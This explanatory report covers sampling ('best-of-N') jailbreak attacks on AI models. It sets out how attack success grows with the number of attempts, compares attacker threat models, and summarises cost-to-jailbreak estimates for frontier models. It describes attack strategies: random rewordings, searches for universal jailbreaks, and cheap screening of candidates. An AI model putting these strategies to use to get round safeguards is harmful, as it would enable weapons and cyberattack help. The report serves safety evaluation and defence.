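# Cheap repeated-attempt attacks on AI safeguards and the threat from low-resource and high-resource actors

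## What is a sampling attack, and who might use one?

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. But a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. In a sampling attack, the attacker repeats a refused request many times, with variations, until one attempt succeeds. An attempt is one request sent to the model and the answer it returns. A short computer program can make thousands of attempts unattended, and each one costs little. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

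The idea became widely known in December 2024 through *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent many slightly altered versions of each harmful request to the leading models at the time. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of their test requests from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies have since superseded those models, so the percentages don't describe current frontier models.

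### Why a refusal is a probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, two runs on the same request can produce different first words, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

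Temperature 0 does not remove all the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the rest mainly to how servers group requests from many users into batches. Batch size changes with traffic, and computers round numbers slightly differently in batches of different sizes. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. Users and testers therefore have no reliable way to get the same answer twice.

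To measure how often this affects refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A separate AI model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, though some of those changes came from inconsistent labelling.

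These figures probably overstate the problem for the most dangerous requests. Much of the inconsistency involved material whose harm is debatable. For 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers carried the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But the answers varied even though Larsen made no attempt to disguise the requests.

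A refusal is therefore described more accurately by the per-attempt chance, p, which is the probability that a single attempt at a particular request succeeds. It might be one in three for a borderline request and one in ten thousand for a flagrant one. A tester who sends a request once and sees a refusal learns little more than that p is probably not close to 1. One refusal is about as likely when p is one in twenty as when it is one in ten thousand, but the difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can try many times.

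Rewording the request adds variation beyond the random draw, because p differs between phrasings. Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4o to 56% of their requests by trying 500 altered versions of each, 22 times the rate they got by resending the original wording 500 times. Their explanation is that the alterations spread the model's possible answers over a wider range, so more draws produce something other than a refusal.

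### Jailbreaks, safeguards and how testers count

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, from refusal training to account bans and identity checks. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards apply to people who already have access to the model, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the protection working as new jailbreaks appear.

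One common system safeguard is the classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules. The rules it describes in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* allow the model to help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemicals. When a model has a classifier, an attempt must get past both the classifier and the model's own training.

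A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies likens it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic remark. It is much more useful to an attacker than a narrower jailbreak because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of test requests in at least one field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

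A sampling attack on a single request usually yields something weaker than a universal jailbreak. When Hughes and colleagues resent inputs that had already worked, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The first success was either luck or a phrasing that works somewhat more often. Someone who needs answers to fifty different questions may have to run fifty searches, whereas finding a universal jailbreak takes only one. An attacker can also use repeated attempts to look for a universal jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues estimate what such a search costs. In July 2026 their random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the two companies whose models were so easily jailbroken in 2024. The search left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so finding none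 is good evidence that a model resists cheap attacks but weaker evidence that it resists adaptive ones.

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that succeed at least once within N attempts per request. The rate can't be interpreted without knowing N. When Hughes and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of 159 requests once, in plain words, the rate was 0.6%, or about one request in the whole set. With 10,000 altered attempts allowed per request, the rate for the same model and requests was 78%. That figure is the share of requests that eventually succeeded, not the chance that any given attempt would succeed, and most attempts failed.

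Hughes and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete, and they checked the flagged answers by hand. An attacker also has to check the answers. Ten thousand attempts will produce many correct answers and many fluent but wrong ones, and a person with no training in chemistry or biology may be unable to tell them apart.

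A successful jailbreak does not necessarily provide uplift, which is how much a model improves an actor's chance of causing harm over the tools already available. A jailbreak that extracts what any textbook contains gives almost no uplift. Researchers measure uplift through uplift studies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as comparisons between people who have a model and people who have only a baseline such as the internet. In one such trial from March 2026, described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. Accuracy on set tasks does not show that novices could build a working weapon, but it suggests that the answers safeguards block can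 be useful.

### Closed and open-weight models

All this assumes that the safeguards stay in place during the attack, which depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model runs on servers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for suspicious patterns, update its filters and cut off accounts. A sampling attack on a closed model is easy to notice because most of its requests are refused.

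Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model without the developer's supervision. Zhang points out that a malicious user can then disable the external filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, and that the developer can never recall the release. Someone with the skill to do this has little need to repeat a request ten thousand times, so sampling attacks are chiefly a problem for closed models. But open-weight models also limit how much a closed model's safeguards can achieve. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a capability that a company guards well today may soon be downloadable.

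### What a threat model states

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it. A threat model sets this out: who might attack, with what resources, and what harm they seek. The people at the two ends of the range have little in common. A low-resource actor is an individual or small group with little money, time or specialist skill. A high-resource actor is an organisation, usually a state programme, with experts, large budgets and years to work. A safeguard that wears out the first in an evening may cost the second a rounding error. (Security and biosecurity analysts have ranked the actors in between much more finely.)

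The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which attackers a safeguard must stop and what they assume about those attackers. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The coding-model company Magic gave the most concrete one: a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. OpenAI's policy includes labels such as "terrorists" and "professional hackers" without describing them further. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described nobody in particular. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such descriptions, although they cannot correct a mistake after release.

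Because of this gap, test results depend heavily on N, the number of attempts allowed. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better fits the time and money an attacker can sustain, and the answer depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. A single-attempt test assumes, usually without saying so, an attacker who gives up after one refusal. That assumption fits a curious teenager reasonably well, but not someone with a computer who has decided to hurt people. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate was 0.6% with one attempt and 78% with repeated attempts. Far smaller numbers of attempts can matter too. The *International AI Safety Report* update says that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could still get past safeguards about half the time.

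A test with a very large N can mislead in the other direction. A result at 10,000 attempts describes an attacker who has automated the work and whose account survives thousands of refusals, so it is a poor guide to what ordinary users will run into. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI safety testing, therefore recommends that testers fix the number of attempts and the stopping rule before they begin, and report success at several attempt budgets. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, similarly objects that a success rate alone leaves out how much work an attack took, which can differ greatly between two models with the same rate.

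Almost anyone who can write or borrow a short program has the skill to use a sampling attack. In 2024, a run of 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o cost Hughes and colleagues $9 and reached a 50% success rate. People with harmful aims already turn to AI models. Timm and colleagues list lone attackers who planned shootings and bombings, terrorist groups, and states that carried out cyberattacks. These cases show a demand for harmful help, but they don't show that the people involved got it by repeated attempts.

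The actors who can afford the most attempts are often not the ones who would gain most from an answer. A state weapons programme could pay for millions of attempts, but its staff already know much of what they could learn from the model. A novice would gain far more but has far less to spend. In the policy Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind likewise expects "low to medium resourced actors" to get the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, the policy also mentions well-resourced states, so who gains most may differ by the kind of harm.

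To stop everyone, a developer would have to make a successful attack too expensive even for a state. Hughes and colleagues suspected that enough attempts might eventually get any request through, although they did not test beyond 10,000. If more money always buys more success, a developer has to decide how strong its protection should be and which attackers it should stop.

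## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

### A single request

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every attempt has the same 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts and 95% within 300.

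Other values of p only stretch or squeeze this curve. The chance of success is about 10% when N is a tenth of 1/p, 63% when N equals 1/p, and 95% when N is three times 1/p. If p is one in 10,000, an attacker will probably fail with 1,000 attempts but almost certainly succeed with 30,000. Each doubling of N squares the chance of failure, so going from 30,000 to 60,000 attempts reduces it from 5% to 0.25%.

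Real test sets don't behave like this. If p were just 0.1% for every request, almost all requests would succeed within 10,000 attempts. But 22% of the requests that Hughes and colleagues tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed after that many.

### Why the average rises slowly

This is because p differs enormously from one request to another. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each request separately, using Hughes and colleagues' records for 159 requests and seven models. Each request followed the steep curve above, but the average over all requests rose far more slowly. For six of the seven models, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in N multiplied it by about the same factor. The same pattern appears when models, the "monkeys" of the title, get many tries at a mathematics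 problem.

A made-up test set of five requests shows how this happens. Suppose the chance that a single attempt succeeds is one in 10 for the first request, one in 100 for the second, and one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 for the rest. The average success rate across the five is 15% after 10 attempts at each, 35% after 100, 55% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. For each request, success goes from unlikely to nearly certain within a thirtyfold range of N. That range starts at a higher N for each successive request, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about one more request to those that succeed.

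A true power law requires a particular distribution of hard requests. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests below any small value of p is proportional to p^b, then the share that has not yet succeeded is proportional to (1/N)^b, which is N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the requests thin out towards p = 0 in this way.

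The seventh model, Llama 3 8B, also fits the explanation. Its success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

The growth rate therefore depends partly on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common because people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to report a tidy pattern. A set of only flagrant weapons requests could give quite a different curve from one that also includes requests involving insults and petty fraud.

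Early attempts produce many successes because some requests are barely protected. Later attempts go almost entirely to the harder requests. An attacker who needs one particular answer faces the single steep curve for that request rather than the average curve. The attacker doesn't know p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and learns from each refusal only that p is probably lower than it seemed.

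The spread of p also explains why repeated attempts can still succeed against a defence that stops nearly all of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B under different defences. When the model checked its own input for harm, it stopped 99.8% of the attempts, but at least one attempt got through on 12 of the requests. A separate classifier stopped 95.6%, so it let through about twenty times as many attempts, but on only 10 requests. Repeated successes on the same request raise the average success rate without increasing the number of requests that succeed, so a few successes spread over many requests can defeat the defence on more requests than many successes concentrated on a few.

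### A law for the failure rate

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this picture into a formula that testers can fit to a small experiment. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

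p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

A smaller α means more requests have a per-attempt chance of success, p, near 0, and a smaller β means more have p near 1.

For a request with a given p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. To get the failure rate for the whole test set, multiply this by the density and add up over every possible p. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another Beta curve and the sum has an exact answer:

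failure rate after N attempts = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β) is the total area under the curve p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). When N is large, the ratio is very close to

failure rate ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. C is constant for a given α and β, so α alone determines how fast the failure rate falls.

Intuitively, the law holds because each failure is evidence that a request is hard. Under the Beta assumption, a request that has failed N times has an expected chance of α / (α + β + N) of succeeding on the next attempt, or roughly α/N when N is large. If α is 0.4, a request that has failed 1,000 times has about a 0.04% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. Each further attempt therefore succeeds for about a fraction α/N of the remaining requests, so the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion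 to N^(−α).

A tester who has measured the failure rate at some small number of attempts n, and has estimated α from the same data, can then predict it at a larger N:

failure rate at N = failure rate at n × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests, using three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges. One attack altered the text at random, and the other two used a specially trained model to write the attack. For each combination of attack, model and judge, they made 10,000 attempts per request, then used only 100 of those attempts to predict the attack success rate at 1,000. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

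The obvious alternative estimates p for each request from its 100 attempts and puts the estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its predictions were off by 12.04 points. It goes wrong on requests that never succeeded in the 100 attempts, because it sets their p to zero and so predicts that they will never succeed. For the random alterations against GPT-4.1 mini, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. This method predicted 77.2%, and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

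The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, but it passed a statistical check in only nine of the twelve combinations. Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors tend to be underestimates of success, which matters for the dispute below. They didn't test frontier models, because of the expense.

### How a weaker attack can overtake

When two attacks have different values of α, the one that is less successful at first can overtake the other as N grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one of the trained attack models did better than random alteration on a single attempt; the fitted values imply success rates of about 27% and 15%. By 15 attempts random alteration was ahead, and at 1,000 its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained attack. Random alteration had an α of 0.37, and the trained attack had an α of 0.16. The trained attack worked very well on some requests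 and almost never on others, and repetition helps little when attempts on the remaining requests almost never succeed.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the open-weight model Vicuna 7B. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points under one set of rules and trailed it by 50 under another. The two sets of rules differed in both the layout of the search and the number of answers allowed, so the result can't separate the two effects. Still, a ranking of attacks at one value of N doesn't reliably predict the ranking at another.

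A larger α therefore means faster growth. The paper by Feng and colleagues contains a remark that has this backwards: it describes a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly and that a high success rate takes few attempts. Their own formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate gives the opposite:

attempts needed = n × (failure rate at n / target failure rate)^(1/α)

When α is small, the exponent 1/α is large, so success takes many more attempts. The formula also did well in tests. Based on 200 attempts per request, it predicted that random alteration would reach 95% success on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and it actually took 484.

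### The price of halving the failure rate

For rough planning, a simpler expression does nearly the same work:

failure rate = (1 + N/b)^(−a)

The exponent a corresponds to α, and b is roughly the number of attempts at which the curve begins to bend. The formula is almost exact when every p is small and its values follow a gamma distribution, a close relative of the Beta. The correction that Feng and colleagues use for small N has the same form. With no attempts, the formula correctly gives a failure rate of 100%. Once N is much larger than b, the 1 is negligible and the formula becomes a power law.

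In that range, halving the failure rate requires multiplying N by 2^(1/a), which is 5.7 at a = 0.4 and 32 at a = 0.2. If each attempt costs about the same, the total cost grows by the same factor.

With b = 10 and a = 0.4, 16% of requests have not yet succeeded after 1,000 attempts each. Reducing that share to 8% takes about 5,700 attempts per request, and reducing it to 4% takes about 32,000. With a = 0.2 and the same b, 40% have not succeeded after 1,000 attempts. Reaching 20% then takes about 32,000 attempts, and reaching 10% takes about a million.

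A defender therefore wants *a* to be small. Training that makes every request a little harder, by cutting every *p* to a tenth, leaves *a* unchanged and raises *b* tenfold, so the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same result. Making a core of requests extremely hard lowers *a*, and the number of attempts needed then rises faster as the attacker aims for a higher success rate.

### Is there a fixed exponent?

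All these sums treat a as a constant. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that, and they disagree about why.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that growth can switch from a power law to something much faster. Their formula for the failure rate at large N has an extra term:

failure rate ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν corresponds to α. The new number μ depends on the best-protected requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the power law continues. If every attempt has at least some minimum chance of success, even on the safest request, μ is approximately that minimum, and the failure rate falls exponentially once N passes 1/μ.

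In their experiments, plain repetition gave a power law. When the attacker also added text optimised to weaken the refusal, the smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the exponential collapse. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under that attack. They interpret this to mean that a strong enough attack on a weak enough model leaves no request fully protected.

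Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential collapse in such data can come from the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all the others, the average failure rate is the attack's chance of failing on that request divided by the number of requests in the set, and a single request always follows the steep curve. Biroli made 10,000 altered attempts at each of 400 requests and recomputed the curve for random subsets. Larger subsets stayed on the slow curve for longer before breaking away, as expected if the hardest request is responsible. The same thing happened with Llama 3 8B in the data Schaeffer and colleagues analysed.

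Errors by the automated judge can also create a false collapse. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand gives every request an apparent p of at least 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts, it will have marked as broken 63% of the requests that never produced a harmful answer. Biroli tested two judges on the same answers from Qwen2.5 3B and found that the breakaway came at about 100 attempts under one and beyond 10,000 under the stricter one. A manual check found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the looser judge were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all the answers flagged only by the looser judge were false alarms.

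Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests unchanged to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, while one that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 25.

Biroli goes further and rejects the fixed power law as well. In this model each request has a barrier E, with p equal to e^(−E), and the barriers follow a bell curve. A bell curve contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. As N grows the attack runs short of them, and the exponent creeps upwards. On Qwen2.5 7B, under the stricter judge, the exponent measured at each point was:

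| Attempts per request | Measured exponent | Increase in attempts that halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | about 210 times |
| 100 | 0.24 | about 18 times |
| 300 | 0.37 | about 6.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | about 3.7 times |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | about 2.9 times |

The last column gives 2^(1/a) for each exponent a, assuming the exponent stays fixed from that point on. No single request dominated the average anywhere in this range, so the size of the test set can't explain the drift.

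Biroli has the better evidence on the drift. Biroli's law was fitted on up to 100 altered versions of each request and checked on up to 10,000. On this model, its predictions of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were typically off by about 7% of that share, compared with about 70% for the Beta law of Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also noticed that their own predictions tended to underestimate success, and a rising exponent would produce the same bias.

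The evidence against Halder and colleagues is weaker. Biroli tested only random alterations, and says the model doesn't describe attacks that improve step by step. Most of the runs added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do to a closed model, although a smaller run with ordinary character changes gave the same general pattern. An optimised attack might still give every request some minimum chance of success. Both papers rely mainly on small open-weight models, so neither establishes how the most capable models behave. For plain sampling attacks, though, both papers conclude that there is no sudden collapse as long as the test set has enough hard requests.

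### What a drifting exponent means for rich attackers

A tester with a small budget measures the exponent where N is small. If the exponent rises with N, that measurement overstates how well the safeguard resists a well-funded attacker. On Qwen2.5 7B, a tester who stopped at 100 attempts would have concluded that each halving of the failure rate takes 18 times as many attempts. An attacker who had already made 3,000 attempts would have needed less than three times as many for the next halving.

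Forecasts become less accurate the further they extend beyond the number of attempts tested. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000, they were off by less than two percentage points on average, so a developer worried about hobbyists can reasonably rely on a forecast over that range. Nobody has checked a forecast from 100 attempts to ten million. For attackers who could afford that many, a fitted power law is better treated as a lower bound on their success rate than as a best guess, provided that every request has some chance of succeeding.

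Forecasts also depend on whether the tested requests resemble the ones a serious attacker would send. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly extrapolates from small tests to the scale of a deployed product, but leaves checking whether the test set captures the extreme tail to later work. The tail matters most with a rich attacker, for whom the easy requests cost almost nothing.

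### When the formulas stop applying

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that attempts are independent. Zhang and colleagues accidentally violated this assumption by sending the same text 100 times to a model at temperature 0, and later realised that they had in effect copied a single attempt. They reran everything at a higher temperature and now recommend counting how many of the N answers are distinct.

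Partial dependence is harder to notice. Suppose one rewording in ten always works and the other nine never do. An attacker who tries ten rewordings drawn at random succeeds at least once 65% of the time, while one who draws a single rewording and samples ten answers to it succeeds only 10% of the time, because those answers either all work or all fail. The average p is 10% in both cases. Biroli shows in general that repeated answers to one rewording never do better than the same number of fresh rewordings, so an attacker who pays the same for both should always reword.

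Attackers can also raise p from one attempt to the next by studying refusals and adjusting their requests. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the chance of success grows faster than a law fitted to repetition without such adjustments would predict.

The safeguards may also change during the attack. Each fitted curve describes one fixed version of a model and its filters. If the developer notices the attack and patches the weakness, p falls for every later attempt, and earlier failures are little help in estimating the new value. An account ban caps N. For a closed model, the curve therefore shows how an attack would go if the developer didn't intervene. This caveat doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because the developer can't patch or block access to a copy the attacker already has.

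### Levelling off or slow growth

Finally, some requests may have a p of exactly zero. A filter that blocks a request in every wording the attacker can produce has this effect, and no number of attempts will get past it. If a share z of the requests is like this, Feng and colleagues show that the law becomes

success rate = (1 − z) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

The success rate then levels off at 1 − z, however many more attempts the attacker makes. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of attack by the computing power they use, and also fits a curve that rises and then flattens.

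The difference matters a lot to a developer, because a safeguard protects some requests even from a state if attack success levels off, but only until someone pays for enough attempts if success keeps growing slowly. A small test can't distinguish the two. The table compares two invented cases. In the slow-growth case, attacks can eventually succeed on every request, with a = 0.2 and b = 10. In the levelling-off case, 60% of the requests follow a faster curve, with a = 0.4 and b = 10, and attacks never succeed on the other 40%.

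| Attempts per request | Success rate, slow growth | Success rate, levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% |
| 100 | 38% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 59% |

The columns differ by at most two points up to 100 attempts. With 159 requests, chance can move a result near 38% by as much as seven points either way, so a tester who stopped at 100 attempts could not tell which case was real. At a million attempts, the columns differ by 31 points.

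The chance of success per attempt, p, is hard to estimate for requests that have never succeeded. If a request fails N times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. A hundred refusals are compatible with a p of 3%, and 10,000 refusals with a p of one in 3,300. Schaeffer and colleagues note that they could count the requests in their data with a p below the resolution of the test, but couldn't tell how far below it each one was.

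Even Biroli's large experiments ran into this limit. When both judges had to agree that an attempt succeeded, 39 of the 400 requests had no success in 10,000 attempts on the smaller Qwen model, and 43 had none on the larger one. On a different set of 200 requests, 135 had no success in 1,950 attempts under the same rule. The Beta law, the power law and Biroli's own law predicted the results for this second set about equally well, because so few requests had any success that the data could barely distinguish between the laws.

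The most efficient way to estimate α makes the problem worse. In simulations with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This works if every request can eventually succeed. But ten attempts can barely distinguish a p of one in a thousand from a p of zero, so a developer who wants to know whether a safeguard holds against a very well-funded attacker has to make more attempts at the requests that haven't succeeded yet.

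## What does it cost to get past today's safeguards?

The growth curves show the number of attempts, but not the money and hours an attacker spends. The cost to jailbreak is the expected amount an attacker spends before finding a working jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading commercial models.

### How FAR.AI ran the test

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million candidates, each a combination of techniques that an attacker can apply to any request. The team drew 1,000 candidates at random. One experienced tester put together another 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work.

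They tried all 1,500 on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical details with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

Trying every candidate on every request would have taken over two million answers, so the team filtered the candidates in stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it got harmful help on at least four, it went on to 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, it went on to all 72. A candidate that then succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

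A smaller AI model scored the answers, and its scores matched human labels on 89% of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published success counts are probably too low.

### What expert guidance added

On Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 hand-built candidates (77%) were universal, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the hand-built candidates (46%) were universal, compared with 18 of the random ones (2%). Someone choosing as well as FAR.AI's tester would need to try one or two candidates on average to find a universal one, compared with about 16 for a random search on Grok and 56 on Gemini.

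The hand-built jailbreaks also tended to work in more domains, but they didn't expose new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, random candidates almost always did best in the same combinations as the expert's jailbreaks.

Neither method found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which the team had tested two weeks earlier. Expertise made a large difference against weak safeguards but no visible difference against strong ones. However, the tester had to spread the 500 candidates evenly over 23 basic approaches and couldn't adjust them in response to a model's answers. The Fable 5 result is also for the version that returned from a recall on 1 July with a new classifier, according to the security company F5 (2026).

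Biology was the best-defended domain. The random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. The expert found ten on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no better protected in the other four domains. The scoring may explain part of this, because it missed a third of the successful biological answers. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, since biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 met the same threshold.

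### From spending to a price

The simplest way to calculate the cost of a universal jailbreak is to divide total spending by the number found. For the random search, this gives about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok (at most 9 cents per answer) and $5,000 on Gemini (at most 13 cents).

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The technical results don't support its description of $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain. A jailbreak counted towards that figure if it was universal in any one domain, and none was universal in biology.

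This kind of average is a poor guide to what one attacker would pay, because an attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and has to test it enough to know that it is reliable. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. Otherwise, the attacker extends the test to 103 attempts, and stops at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 75% of them. That is enough attempts to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger.

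The expected cost is then

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

where

attempts per candidate = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

and s is the share of candidates that survive the first eight attempts.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates pass the first test, and one in 50 passes both tests. On average, the attacker makes about 12.75 attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates to find one that passes both, for a total of about 640 attempts, or $64.

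The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common, and it raises the price as they share more techniques. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. That is true, but an attacker drawing at random from this pool would hit one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten distinct jailbreaks. The factor makes more sense as an allowance for how much a single patch would fix than as part of the attacker's costs.

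The table shows the resulting prices for the attacker who screens candidates first and for one who gives every candidate the full 103 attempts.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
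| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Skipping the quick screen makes the search 5 to 11 times as expensive. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the same test results give a price of $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings, which changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. The prices are therefore much better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

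### When the search finds nothing

If no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite price, so Timm and colleagues instead use a lower bound based on the statistical rule of three.

The same reasoning applies to candidates as to a request that keeps failing. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all possible candidates work. An attacker drawing candidates at random would then need to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying the number of candidates by the cost of testing each one gives a dollar cost, which FAR.AI puts at $14,200.

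This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, about one attacker in four would find one within the first 100. A clean result on 1,000 candidates also doesn't rule out 300,000 working combinations, which is 0.3% of 100 million.

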